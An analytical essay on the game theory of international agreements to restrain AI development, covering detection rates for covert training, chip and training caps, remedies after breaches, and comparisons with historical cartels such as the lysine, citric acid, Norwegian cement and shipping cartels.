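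Aarne and Petrie ask which agreement gives the first party to defect the smaller advantage. Let U be the value of winning an AI race when mutual restraint is worth 1, D the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and W the first defector's chance of winning. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Restraint holds if

$$U(1-D)W < 1$$

With U at 1.5 and D, the risk of catastrophe, at 10%, a party will defect only if it expects at least a 74% chance of winning. If U is 2, the threshold falls to 56%, and D would have to be about one third to raise it to 75%. The model accounts for the chance that a defection goes unnoticed only through its effect on W, the chance of winning.

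Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification agreement would probably be more stable than rules built into chips. When one side defects from a verification agreement, the other can abandon the limits at once. A party that secretly learned to disable the rules on its chips would have a longer head start, because its rivals would still have to find a way around the rules on their own. The exception would be a breach that let one side win or cause a catastrophe within a few hours, which they considered implausible in 2025.

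One drawback of verification is a "compute overhang". The parties keep large stocks of unrestricted chips, so a very fast and dangerous race could follow if the agreement collapses. That danger may deter defection, since a higher D makes racing less attractive. A training cap without a chip cap creates the same overhang, which lets the victim of a breach respond quickly but also lets the cheater finish its run quickly.

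A chip cap slows both sides. Suppose it lengthens a covert training run from three months to twelve, but also slows the victim's catch-up, so that the half-life of the lead grows from four months to two years. If the lead fades from the start, deterrence requires a detection rate of about 1.0% a month with or without the cap. The cap makes deterrence easier only if the half-life grows less than about sixfold. If the victim would never catch up anyway, the cap lowers the required rate from 14.2% to 3.3%.

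Neither cap stops algorithms from improving. Aarne and Petrie note that algorithms could keep improving under limits on model size, training data or computation, and a state with more chips could run more AI research assistants to improve them. A limit on total data-centre computing power would slow this progress, and inspectors could enforce it by tracking the chip supply, without the proposed processors. They would have to account for older chips and for any that a government claimed to have lost. Capping both training and chips closes more loopholes, but it requires more inspection and creates more chances for false alarms.

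| Option | What it leaves open | What inspectors must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Cap training only | Growing chip stocks that shorten covert runs; better training methods; a fast race if the agreement fails | The size and purpose of computations at large data centres, and any hidden models left by past training |
| Cap chips only | Any training that fits on the permitted chips, including more capable models as methods improve; a slow recovery for the victim of a breach | Chip production, sales and locations, including older stocks and chips reported missing |
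| Cap both | Better methods; covert training on permitted or hidden chips; a slow recovery for the victim of a breach | Everything in the two rows above |

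## Deciding what happens to a caught cheater's gains

Whichever limits the parties choose, a covert training run may finish before inspectors find it. Resuming the race punishes the cheater but doesn't remove its lead, because it still has the model it trained in secret. Gan simplifies his game by giving the cheater no way to stop, pay or give anything back, but a real agreement can include such options. It could require a rollback, make the cheater compensate the others, let the others train until they catch up, or be suspended for a fixed time and then resumed.

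### How two cartels settled overselling

Two cartels of the early 1990s relied on compensation. One sold lysine, an additive for animal feed, and the other sold citric acid, which goes into food, drinks and detergents. Members negotiated prices privately with industrial buyers, so they couldn't see what the others charged. Each cartel therefore gave its members quotas and compared their sales against them.

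The citric acid producers set up their scheme at a meeting in Basel in March 1991, according to the European Commission's decision. Each firm reported its monthly sales to the secretary of an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, a Swiss drug company, and the secretary telephoned the figures back to all the firms. A firm that ended the year over its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from firms that had fallen short of theirs.

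By the end of 1991, Haarmann & Reimer, owned by the German company Bayer, owed the American grain processor ADM a compensating purchase of 7,000 tonnes. It was reluctant to buy, but the Hoffmann-La Roche executive told it that refusing would destroy the trust the cartel depended on. By ADM's count, it eventually bought almost 7,200 tonnes. Another member, Jungbunzlauer, later denied that a general compensation system had ever existed, but the Commission rejected that claim.

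Sources disagree about whether anyone audited the figures. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, write that independent Swiss auditors checked them, and ADM told the lysine producers the same in 1993. The Commission's decision says that nobody audited them independently, but that members could compare them with totals from their trade association.

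The lysine producers copied the scheme, and the Japanese company Ajinomoto collected the monthly figures. According to the European Commission's lysine decision of June 2000, they never agreed on who should audit them. The Japanese firms wanted each company to use its own accountants, while Sewon, a Korean producer, wanted one firm to audit everyone. Sewon had some reason to worry, since Harrington and Skrzypacz report that Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons of sales from the cartel's auditors and quote an internal memo: "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business."

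Suppose a firm sells 1,000 tonnes too many at a profit of $500 a tonne. In a forced purchase, it then buys 1,000 tonnes from a rival at the market price and sells them in place of its own output. This transfers the $500,000 profit from the cheater to the rival. Such purchases also looked innocent, because producers in these industries often traded with each other anyway.

### Why small breaches did not end the cartels

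Punishing everyone alike may not deter secret price cuts. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, consider firms that see each other's sales but not their prices. Suppose two firms start a price war whenever either one sells to more than 70% of the market, and at equal prices each has a 5% chance of doing so by luck. A firm that cuts its price slightly might raise its own chance to 6% and lower its rival's to 4%. The chance of a price war is still 10%, so the threat doesn't discourage the cut. They show that this cancellation is general for small price cuts when total demand is fixed, and that payments from firms over quota to firms under it can sustain collusion.

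In their 2011 model, each firm pays the others a fixed amount for every unit it sells. Suppose there are five firms and the payment is 40 cents, split equally among the other four. A firm that takes a sale from a rival pays 40 cents and gives up the 10 cents it would have received had the rival made the sale, so it sets its price as if each unit cost 50 cents more to make. A firm that sells too much, whether through luck or a secret discount, pays for the extra sales that month, and the cartel continues.

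The real cartels tolerated small differences between sales and quotas. In November 1992 the citric acid producers decided that nobody owed compensation for that year because sales were close enough. At a lysine meeting in March 1994, Terrance Wilson of ADM said that if he was sure of selling 67,000 tons by the end of the year, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for." ADM ended the year at 68,334 tons, which a colleague called almost on target.

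Compensation gives members a reason to understate their sales. In the 2011 model, the cartel discourages this by making a permanent price war more likely when total reported sales are low. Demand is sometimes weak even when everyone tells the truth, so honest firms occasionally end up in a price war. The scheme works only if demand doesn't vary too much. In the model's simplest form, with every level of demand in a range equally likely, a five-firm cartel needs the highest level to be less than 1.67 times the lowest. If a firm withholds its report or its payment, the cartel ends for certain.

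So the payments still depend on the threat of a breakdown. The International Steel Agreement of 1926 fined a country $4 for each ton over its quota and paid $2 for each ton under, but Harrington and Skrzypacz note that it had no provision for a country that refused to pay. The payments also covered only what the members had agreed to count. In the citric acid cartel, Jungbunzlauer's rivals accused it of undercutting the agreed prices, which the forced purchases didn't cover, and the cartel was in disarray by May 1995.

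Compensation was common beyond these two cases. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006), a survey of about 20 Commission decisions, lists such purchases among the methods cartels used. *Balancing the Conspiracy's Books*, a law review article on sales between cartel members, describes stable cartels as needing both to penalise firms that oversell and to compensate those that fall short.

### How rollback changes the required detection rate

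A cartel member profits only once from each tonne it sells above its quota, so a matching purchase can cancel the gain. A developer that gets ahead in AI through covert training continues to benefit from its lead, so the other developers have to deal with the lead itself.

In the worked example, restraint is worth 10 a month, a race is worth 6, and δ is 0.99. A month of covert training gives the cheater a permanent lead worth 2 a month, and inspectors can find it at any time with probability p per month. Suppose that when they do, the others remove a share k of the lead and then race forever.

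Until discovery, the cheater gets the full 2 a month. Afterwards it gets 2(1 − k) a month forever, which is worth 200(1 − k). The value of one month's covert training, U, is therefore

$$U = 2 + 0.99\left[\,p \times 200(1-k) + (1-p)U\,\right] = \frac{2+198p(1-k)}{0.01+0.99p}$$

As before, the expected loss from the end of the agreement is 396p, and restraint holds if this is at least U.

- If k is 0, U is 200 whatever p is, so p must be at least 200/396, or 50.5%.
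- If k is one half, the condition becomes 392p² + 3.96p ≥ 2 + 99p, which requires a p of 26.2%.
- If k is 1, it becomes 392p² + 3.96p ≥ 2, which requires a p of 6.7%.

With a full rollback, inspectors can take 15 months on average to find the training, compared with two months without one. The required detection rate doesn't fall to zero because the cheater still benefits from the lead until inspectors find the training.

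With rollback, patience again helps lower the required rate. As δ approaches 1, that rate approaches (1 − k)v/(c − r), which is 50% with no rollback, 25% when half the lead is removed and zero when all of it is. At a δ of 0.999, the required rate is 2.2% with full rollback and 25.1% with half.

The agreement could also resume after a race of T months. The cheater would then lose 396(1 − δᵀ) instead of 396, so the required rate would rise.

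| Share of the lead removed | Race forever | Race for five years | Race for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Half | 26.2% | 56.7% | Impossible |
| Three quarters | 15.0% | 30.6% | 61.8% |
| All | 6.7% | 10.1% | 14.9% |

A penalty with an end date therefore works only if the others can remove most of the lead. Otherwise the cheater can wait out the penalty and then benefit from both the lead and the agreement. A smaller training allowance or a ban on buying chips could replace a race as the penalty. Either would have the same effect on the cheater if it reduced its payoff by 4 a month for as long, and it would spare everyone else. Some penalty is still necessary, because if a party caught cheating lost only its lead, it could train covertly at no risk and keep whatever it earned in the meantime.

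### When the cheater pays instead

If the others can't remove a cheater's lead, they can fine the cheater and keep the agreement going. In the same example, suppose the cheater pays a fixed fine for each month of covert training that inspectors discover. At a detection rate of 10%, the fine has to be about 220, slightly more than the 200 the lead is worth, to make up for the months before the cheater pays. At a rate of 1%, it has to be about 400.

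Payments have an advantage when inspectors make mistakes. A race started by a false alarm harms every party, whereas a wrongly accused party's payment goes to the others. If all parties are equally likely to be accused, the payments roughly cancel out over time.

The cheater also has to be willing to pay, and it won't pay more than 400, because that is how much more staying in the agreement is worth to it than racing. At a detection rate of 10%, a party that had trained covertly for two months would owe 440 and would do better to leave, so compensation suits small breaches. Haarmann & Reimer had to be pressed to buy from ADM even though, by its own account, the purchases came to less than 2% of its average annual sales.

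A deposit paid at the start would avoid the problem, since the others would already hold the money. If the cheater keeps a permanent lead and also faces a race, the deposit must be about 1,600 at a detection rate of 10% a month, four times what the agreement is worth to each party. Few governments would hand that much to a body that might accuse them wrongly.

### What could be rolled back for AI

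Inspectors could watch a cheater delete a model's weights, but they couldn't be sure that the cheater had no other copy. Harrington and Skrzypacz describe the same difficulty with sales reports: a firm can prove a sale with an invoice, but no document proves that it made no other sales. The cheater could also rebuild part of the model from saved outputs.

Chips are easier to confiscate because inspectors can count and remove them. Removing chips leaves the model intact but limits how many copies the cheater can run and how quickly it can train a successor. Giving the chips to the injured parties would also compensate them, though the chips would lose value as newer ones appeared.

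Know-how can't be rolled back, so a team that had deleted its weights could repeat the work faster and with fewer chips. If know-how accounts for half of the lead, deleting the weights lowers the required detection rate only from 50.5% to 26.2%. If it accounts for a quarter, the rate falls to 15.0%. An agreement could instead require the team to explain its methods to the other parties, which would remove its advantage.

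The cheater could share the weights on the same principle. If the model is valuable only because the others don't have it, sharing removes the lead as completely as deleting the model would, and nobody has to prove that the weights are gone. But some of a model's value may not depend on being ahead. A government that trained a model to find new drugs could still use it after sharing it. If half of the 2 a month comes from having the model and half from being the only one with it, sharing has the same effect as removing half of the lead.

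Sharing also spreads whatever made the model dangerous. If each holder has a 2% chance a year of letting the weights leak or be stolen, going from one holder to five raises the yearly risk from 2% to almost 10%. If the parties agreed to restraint because such a model could help someone attack power grids or build a biological weapon, sharing it might do more harm than leaving one party ahead. Sharing also raises every party's capability, so settling several breaches this way would gradually defeat the purpose of the limit.

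It would be less risky to let the injured parties query the model while it stayed under joint guard, or to give them only the results that help them defend themselves, such as a list of software flaws to repair. Both options would give them less than the weights would, so the cheater would keep part of its lead. If a model is dangerous mainly because others might obtain it, deletion is probably the better remedy, even though inspectors can't fully verify it.

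### Letting the injured party catch up

Under a right to catch up, the cheater stops training and the others train until they are level. Nobody has to hand over or delete anything, and the others regain their position by their own work. The time this takes depends on how much they learn from the cheater. Gan shows that if a follower has been keeping pace with a leader that then halts, the follower needs

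$$\frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

months to close each month of the lead, where u is the ratio of its progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so a follower that depends on it takes longer.

| Share of progress that comes from diffusion | Months needed to close a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| Half | 8.3 |
| 80% | 12.1 |

Modest help doesn't shorten the catch-up by much. In the 12-month case, Gan calculates that cutting either the follower's own research or its diffusion by 10% adds about 0.6 months, so a 10% increase in either would save about the same. To catch up in a few months, the injured party would need a large share of the cheater's methods or chips, which would be close to sharing.

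As a deterrent, a right to catch up works like a gradual rollback. If the others catch up with a half-life of four months and the cheater still loses the benefits of the agreement, the required detection rate is 8.2%, the same as calculated earlier for a lead that inspectors can find at any time. But the parties end up with more capable models than the agreement allowed, and inspectors have to confirm that the cheater has stopped training while everyone else continues. The others might also be slow to finish, since catching up gives them a legitimate reason to train. The agreement would need to state in advance what level they may reach and how inspectors will measure it.

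### Bargaining after a breach

The threat to race forever is also weak because, once inspectors have found the training, both sides would gain by calling off the race. Each gets 4 a month less from racing than from restraint. If the cheater expects the others to forgive it, it has little to fear.

A lead also improves the cheater's bargaining position. Suppose a race would now be worth 8 a month to the cheater and 4 to its victim, while a new agreement would still be worth 20 a month to the two together. They could divide that total however they liked, for instance by giving the cheater a larger training allowance. If they split the gain over racing equally, the cheater gets 12 a month and the victim 8. The cheater was also getting 12 while its training was secret, 10 from the agreement and 2 from the lead, so it loses nothing by being caught, and better detection wouldn't deter it.

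Something similar happened in the lysine cartel. In December 1993 the producers gave Sewon a quota of either 34,000 or 37,000 tonnes, depending on an audit of the Japanese firms' sales. By May 1994 Sewon was selling at a rate above 34,000 tonnes a year, and Ajinomoto told it to buy an amount equal to the excess from the other producers. Sewon replied that the lower figure had depended on an audit that never took place. In August it demanded 50,000 tonnes for 1995, and it later stopped sending in its sales figures.

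ADM responded by threatening to flood the Korean market and push the price down to $1.30 a kilogram, when Sewon was budgeting for $2.20. Kyowa, another Japanese producer, suggested buying Sewon out. A month after that meeting, Ajinomoto and Sewon agreed that Sewon would keep to 37,000 tonnes for 1994, cooperate on prices and continue to send in its figures. Sewon had already turned down an offer of 39,000 tonnes for the following year.

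Sewon had a real grievance about the audit, so this wasn't simple cheating. It was also preparing to expand its plant, which probably strengthened its bargaining position. Still, Sewon sold more than the other members thought it was entitled to, and it got the higher quota and the offer of a larger one.

New terms that reflect the cheater's lead may not last either. Gan's agreement lasts until month 18.9 when the two countries expect equal shares of control from a race, but only until month 2.9 when the leader expects 60%. The weaker country gains less from restraint, so it is more tempted to break out, and deterring it takes more monitoring than it is willing to pay for.

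Economists call a punishment renegotiation-proof if the parties would not agree to cancel it when the time came. Compensation comes closer to this than a race does, because the injured party receives the payment and has a reason to insist on it. The others could also refuse to discuss new terms until the cheater had given up its lead. In the example, giving up the lead would return the payoffs from racing to 6 each, and an equal split would then give each side 10 again. But the cheater could offer its victim 8 a month to let it keep its lead, and a victim that expected only 4 from a race might accept. A third party whose consent was required for any new terms could block such a deal, and would have a motive to do so if it expected to be the next victim.

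## Comparing the model with real cartels

Economists' studies of investment, profits and disputes in several real cartels support two parts of the theory. Members overbuilt when more capacity gave them a larger share of sales, and a firm that had already built a large plant got good terms when it joined. These cases don't test the detection rates calculated earlier, because cement kilns and container ships are hard to hide.

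### When shares follow capacity

Norway's cement makers ran a legal cartel from 1923 to 1968. As Röller and Steen (2005) recount in *On the Workings of a Cartel*, it grew out of overbuilding. Three new plants opened between 1916 and 1918, a recession began in 1920, and the industry could soon make almost twice as much cement as Norway bought. After a price war, the firms set up a joint sales office. The office decided how much cement to sell at home and gave each firm a share of those sales equal to its share of total capacity. It did not limit capacity, and the firms exported whatever they didn't sell in Norway.

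Under this rule an extra tonne of capacity earns its owner money in two ways. The firm can export the tonne, and it also gets a slightly larger share of the home market, where the price is higher. Let P be the home price, R the world price, s the firm's share of capacity, Q total output and Q_D the part sold at home. A firm keeps adding capacity until the cost of another tonne, c, reaches

$$c = R + (1-s)\frac{Q_D}{Q}(P-R)$$

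Suppose the home price is 500 kroner, the world price is 300, and two equal firms sell 60% of their output at home. An extra tonne of capacity then moves 0.3 tonnes of home sales from the rival to the firm that built it, which is worth 0.3 × 200, or 60 kroner. The firm will build as long as a tonne costs less than 360 kroner, even though extra cement sells for only 300 abroad.

Until the mid-1950s the firms needed the government's permission to expand, because Norway rationed imported equipment after the Second World War. Once rationing ended, they built quickly, and production rose by 150% between 1955 and 1968 while Norwegian consumption rose by 50%. In 1968 the firms exported 828,000 tonnes, almost as much as they had produced in 1955, and by Röller and Steen's estimate they lost money on every tonne. Similarly, a cap on AI training might look stable while a chip shortage keeps everyone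 from expanding, and the race for capacity would start when the shortage ended.

Röller and Steen give evidence against two other explanations for the overbuilding. One is that the firms expected too much growth at home, but in 1957 the largest of them forecast that Norway would use 1.35 million tonnes in 1967, and it used 1.358 million. The other is that they built extra plants to deter new competitors, but other European producers had the same reason to do so and expanded much later.

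The race for capacity didn't destroy the cartel, which lasted another 13 years. That fits Fershtman and Muller's conclusion that an agreement on price can survive competition in capacity. The members also avoided disadvantageous semicollusion, in which firms do worse than if they had competed. Röller and Steen estimate that from 1955 to 1968 the firms earned about 669 million kroner more than they would have by competing, and about 189 million less than a single merged firm would have. They therefore kept about 78% of the possible gain from cooperating, though only about 69% in 1968, when the waste was greatest.

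The firms merged in 1968, as their latest agreement was running out, and the new company closed the surplus plants during the 1970s. Two rival governments couldn't end a race for chips by merging.

The cartel was legal, so Röller and Steen could use company reports and official statistics on prices, output and exports. They had no direct figures for the cost of capacity, so they estimated it from the formula above, assuming that the firms responded to the rule as the theory predicts. Their estimates of profit therefore depend partly on the theory. The estimated cost closely follows the firms' recorded spending on wages, energy and materials, with a correlation of 0.96, or 0.59 when only year-to-year changes are compared. The evidence of overbuilding doesn't depend on these estimates.

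### How cartel profits paid for ships

Shipping lines also ran legal cartels, called conferences. The members on a route set common freight rates and divided the cargo, often in shares linked to each line's tonnage. *Industry Dynamics with Cartels* (Otani 2023) studies the conferences in the early decades of container shipping, when lines were deciding how many large ships to build. The conferences raised rates above the competitive level by an estimated $1,807 per twenty-foot container from 1973 to 1979 and $998 from 1980 to 1983. These increases were 30% to 70% of the average rate, depending on the route.

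Otani fitted a model of entry, exit and shipbuilding to the lines' decisions between 1973 and 1983 to find out what these profits led them to build. The table shows how many lines the model puts in the larger size classes in 1984, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories. Under full collusion, the members set the price that maximises their joint profit, an extreme that the real conferences came nowhere near.

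| Market and size of line | No cartel | Estimated cartel | Full collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic, largest class | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Asia–Europe, largest class | 1.41 | 1.61 | 1.80 |
| Transpacific, second-largest class | 5.07 | 5.76 | 6.45 |

The cartels led to more large fleets in all three markets. Without the cartels, the shipping lines would have spent 12–23% less on entering the markets and building ships.

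How a conference divided cargo also affected how much its members built. Otani simulated a rule that gave large lines more than their proportional share, and the number of transatlantic lines in the largest class rose from 0.66 to 0.78. Under a rule that favoured small lines, it fell to 0.51. A restraint agreement that gave smaller parties a generous allowance might likewise weaken the incentive to build up chips. But it would also make joining the race more attractive to newcomers, as the small-line rule did in the simulations.

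The conferences never covered the whole market. Between 1966 and 1990, an average of 61 lines operated across the Atlantic outside the conferences and 14 inside, and the outsiders had more total capacity. Otani had no data on the outsiders' prices, so the simulations leave out how the outsiders would have responded. Otani also had to assume that members' shares were proportional to capacity, because the real formulas were often confidential. The ship records are much better, because an industry yearbook listed each ship with its operator, route and size.

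Sea-Land, a large member, openly withdrew from a transpacific market in early 1980 to set its own rates. In 1984 an American law required conferences on US routes to let any member set its own rates. Allowing for fuel prices and economic growth, rates after 1984 were 49% lower than in 1974–79. Otani doesn't claim that Sea-Land's departure caused the fall in rates that began in 1980. Rates also stayed low between Asia and Europe, where the American law didn't apply. Because the law changed, the case can't show whether the extra ships would eventually have broken up the conferences.

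### When members argue about capacity itself

OPEC's members agree on how much oil to produce and leave each government free to expand its capacity. OPEC and its partners, including Russia, calculate a country's quota from a baseline that roughly reflects what it can produce, so a country that has invested in new wells wants a higher baseline. In July 2021 the United Arab Emirates held up a deal until the others agreed to raise its baseline from about 3.2 million barrels a day to 3.5 million. It had asked for 3.8 million. Angola, whose production was declining, rejected a lower quota and announced in December 2023 that it was leaving OPEC.

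In November 2025 the group agreed on a procedure for assessing each member's maximum sustainable capacity, which it will use as the reference for the 2027 baselines. Measuring capacity may settle some arguments, but it also rewards members for investing, much as the Norwegian rule did. A restraint agreement that based training allowances on measured chip stocks would likewise reward governments for acquiring chips, and inspectors would have to resist pressure from governments that wanted a higher measurement.

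### Building first and joining later

The lysine producers' compensation scheme came after a fight over capacity. In 1989 ADM committed to building the world's largest lysine factory in Decatur, Illinois. *Lysine* (Connor, 1998) reports that production started in February 1991 and that the American price fell from $1.30 a pound in 1990 to $0.64 in July 1992. ADM's cost was reportedly between $0.65 and $0.70 a pound, so it was losing money. Its Asian rivals were losing more, because their plants were smaller and older, their raw material cost more, and they had to ship the lysine across the Pacific.

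By April 1992 ADM had a third of the world lysine market, and two of its executives flew to Japan to propose an industry association. The first meeting took place in Mexico City that June. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011) reproduce the producers' allocation for 1992, which gave ADM 48,000 of 185,000 tons, or 26%. Only Ajinomoto received more, although ADM had not made lysine on this scale two years earlier.

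ADM had made no promise to the others, so it was not cheating, but its case shows how a stock of capacity helps in a negotiation. The price war hurt ADM less than its rivals, and they gave it a large quota to end the war, much as the caught cheater in the earlier example could bargain for better terms. A party to talks on AI restraint could gain the same way without breaking any rule, by training as fast as it could before signing. Long public negotiations might therefore speed up the AI race.

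The cartel then restricted output. Prices rose to between $1.08 and $1.13 from October 1993 to August 1994, and production grew at half its historical rate. The cartel ended because Mark Whitacre, the head of ADM's lysine division, became an FBI informant in November 1992 and recorded meetings until the FBI raided the company in June 1995. Connor thinks the cartel could easily have gone undetected.

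Researchers know so much about the lysine cartel because of those recordings and the sales targets seized in the raid. The American Economic Association's *The lysine cartel*, a chart of prices from 1990 to 1996, takes the dates of the conspiracy from court records. It adapts a figure from de Roos's *Examining models of collusion* (2006).

The same sequence of overbuilding, price war and cartel occurred in other industries. Paha (2013), in *Cartel Formation With Endogenous Capacity and Demand Uncertainty*, notes that one citric acid producer expanded greatly in 1985 and 1988, which helped push prices down about 45% by 1990. The citric acid cartel formed the next year. Paha also reports a review of 41 cartels that the European Commission prosecuted between 2001 and 2010. In 28 cases, competition had intensified before the cartel formed, and in 13 the Commission mentioned excess capacity.

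This offers some hope that a race resumed after a breach would end in a new agreement, because the cost of the race would make restraint more attractive. But the review includes only price wars that led to a cartel, so it can't show how often firms fought until one of them closed, as the steamboat companies did.

### When patient firms race

Paha's own model shows when a capacity race leaves the firms unable to agree. Two firms sell nearly identical products. In each period they decide whether to collude on price and how much to invest in capacity. Capacity wears out at random, and demand fluctuates. If the firms collude, they bargain over prices and enforce the agreement by grim trigger. The outcome depends mainly on how quickly capacity wears out and how much the firms value the future.

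| Capacity wears out | Weight on the future | What the firms build | Effect on collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Low | Similar, moderate capacities | A fall in demand often makes a cartel easier to form |
| Quickly | Low | High and somewhat unequal capacities | The larger firm gains little from a cartel, and a fall in demand often makes one harder to form |
| Quickly | High | Very unequal capacities, after a race for dominance | A cartel may not hold, so the firms don't form one |

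In the first row, demand falls and the firms can't get rid of their plants, so they expect a long period of low prices and would rather collude. In the last row, the firms enter a preemption race like the one in Besanko and colleagues' model. The winner then has little to gain from sharing the market, and the threat of a price war may no longer be enough to keep it in an agreement.

The last row is the most worrying for AI. Chips lose value quickly and governments can be patient, and in the worked example both conditions lower the required detection rate. But that example assumes the parties have already agreed and are about equally strong. In Paha's model, firms invest before they agree, and the same two conditions can make them so unequal that they never agree. So patient parties may have a better chance of agreeing early, before either is far ahead.

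Paha based the collusive part of the model on Fershtman and Pakes's model, in which firms are tempted to cut prices when a rival falls behind. In Fershtman and Pakes's simulations, price wars broke out in an industry that could collude but not in one that couldn't. An agreement may therefore break down even without the false alarms in Green and Porter's model. Neither these simulations nor Paha's are evidence about a particular industry, because the economists chose the parameters.

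### How long the effects last

The Norwegian cement makers spent years closing plants they had built to win quotas. Fagart and Boshoff's model of capacity cartels shows why prices may not return to normal even after such closures. CCLE describes three effects in the model's simulations: a ramp-up as the cartel changes capacity, a wind-down after it ends, and a lingering effect, the lasting change in the industry's path described earlier.

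The lingering effect matters in court because customers who sue a cartel must estimate what prices would have been without it. One standard method forecasts the competitive price from data outside the cartel period, and another uses a statistical indicator to separate the cartel years from the rest. Suppose the competitive price is $100, and a cartel raises it to $130 by closing plants. When the cartel ends, some of the plants stay shut and the price falls only to $110. Comparing the cartel years with the years afterwards gives an overcharge of $20, when the true figure is $30. The estimate is a third too low, which is within the 40% error that Fagart and Boshoff report.

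They also conclude that high prices after a cartel ends don't prove that the firms are still colluding. Similarly, if a party stopped its covert AI training but remained ahead a year later, the others might take its lead as evidence that it was still cheating. Inspectors would need to measure the party's capability stock when they found the training and estimate how fast its lead should shrink. Otherwise a single breach could cause a series of false alarms.

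### Why the record is a weak test

Rivals could see most of the capacity in the cement, shipping and lysine cases. The largest Norwegian kilns of the late 1960s could each make 500,000 tonnes a year, and anyone could look up a shipping line's fleet in the yearbook. Lysine and citric acid producers hid their sales rather than their capacity. A member that built in the open faced a detection rate of nearly 100%, so these cases show what happens once everyone knows about a stock of capacity, but not how often firms would build in secret if they had a 3% or 30% monthly chance of discovery. That is the main question for covert training, and there is no good evidence on it from cartels.

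Secret cheating on sales has sometimes destroyed a cartel. The German cement cartel of 1991 to 2002 eventually collapsed because one member cheated systematically. But that member had no hidden production capacity to fall back on once its rivals responded.

The cartels that researchers can study are also unusual. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* notes that cartels leave little data because they are illegal, and Röller and Steen add that confidentiality rules often keep researchers from using what antitrust agencies know. If agencies are more likely to find some kinds of cartel than others, the known cases are not representative.

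Suppose members cheat each other in 50 of 100 cartels. Members who are angry about being cheated talk, so agencies find 20 of these 50 cartels but only 5 of the other 50. A researcher who studied those 25 would conclude that members cheat in 80% of cartels.

The distortion can also go the other way, because a member that cheated without being caught looks loyal in the records. Someone drafting a restraint agreement especially needs to know about this kind of cheating. Firms that considered a cartel but gave up because they didn't trust each other also leave almost no trace, so the known cases can't show how often mistrust prevents an agreement.

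Legal cartels avoid part of this problem because they didn't have to hide. The Norwegian cement makers published annual reports, and the shipping conferences published their freight rates. A restraint agreement between states would probably be public too, so in that respect these cartels are a closer comparison than the lysine cartel. But Norwegian law tolerated the cement cartel, and import tariffs and high shipping costs kept foreign cement out. Parties to an AI agreement might have no such protection from laboratories in countries that hadn't signed.

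## Checking where AI differs from a cartel

Governments disagree about whether they would gain from holding back on AI, whereas nobody doubted that the Norwegian cement makers earned more by selling through one office than by competing for customers. AI also differs from cement in ways that matter once an agreement exists: a race could harm everyone, rivals can't see a hidden model, and a lead might grow instead of fading. Some of these differences make restraint easier than in the cartel models, and others make it harder.

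### Whether states gain from racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing before they reply to it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The case rests on four assumptions:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- A state that controls AGI while its rivals don't can dominate them.
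- Each state's security and prosperity therefore depend on who gets there first.
- At least one rival is already racing or probably will.

Supporters add that racing would bring benefits such as new cures sooner. They also argue that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to assist them, so slowing AI development would slow safety research too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the dispute with payoffs to one of two parties. Only the order of the numbers matters, not their size.

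| View | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Also doubting that a lead is decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, racing gives each party a higher payoff whatever the other does, although both would prefer 3 to 2. Two firms tempted to undercut each other for a single month are in the same position.

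The second row reflects several dangers. Developers could lose control of AGI, the winner of the race could misuse it, or a state that expected to lose could start a war first. AI might also make it easier to find an enemy's nuclear submarines and missiles, which would weaken the threat of retaliation that deters nuclear attack. Better engineering can't solve most of these problems without laws and diplomacy, which take time. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models.

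The third row reflects doubts about the prize, since a state might need to be many generations ahead to dominate its rivals, and such a lead would be hard to keep. A rival could steal the leader's weights or sabotage its data centres. AI companies are generally thought to reach only two or three on a five-point security scale, where five means security against the best-equipped states.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but the third row still slightly favours it. Racing gives the same payoff as holding back if the other party holds back, and a higher one if the other party races, so a party with any doubt about its rival should race. They reply that holding back makes a rival less likely to race, and that deterrence and enforcement can make racing alone less attractive. If those measures reduced the payoff from racing alone to 2.5, a party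 would hold back if it thought its rival's chance of racing was below one third. Their case against racing therefore depends partly on inspection and punishment, which also sustain cartels.

### A danger that both sides share

A price war costs a cartel member some profit, but a race to build advanced AI might end in a catastrophe that leaves every party with nothing. Suppose a race in the worked example has a 1% chance of catastrophe each month. Racing forever is then worth about 302 to each party instead of 600, while restraint is still worth 1,000. The required detection rate therefore falls from 3.0% to 1.7% a month for a lead with a half-life of four months, and from 50.5% to 25.3% for a permanent lead.

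Covert training could itself cause the catastrophe. If one month of covert training had a 1.2% chance of causing it, a lead with a four-month half-life would not be worth the risk, even without inspections. For a permanent lead, the chance would have to be about 17% for the risk not to be worth taking.

This works only if the party believes in the danger. The danger also makes the threat to resume the race less credible, as Gan found.

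*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), examines when danger alone would make two states stop. It responds to critics who say that each state gains by continuing, whatever the other does. Each state chooses once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically relevant fields. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if the other does, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, in which case both states lose C.

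Let P be the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let σ measure how unpredictable the contest is. A state pauses in response to a rival's pause if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1-e^{-0.15/\sigma}\right)(1-P) - 1$$

A similar formula gives the higher cost at which it pauses even if the rival races. The table uses both formulas, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 unless it lists another value.

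| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal states | C of 1.6 or more | C of 8.9 or more |
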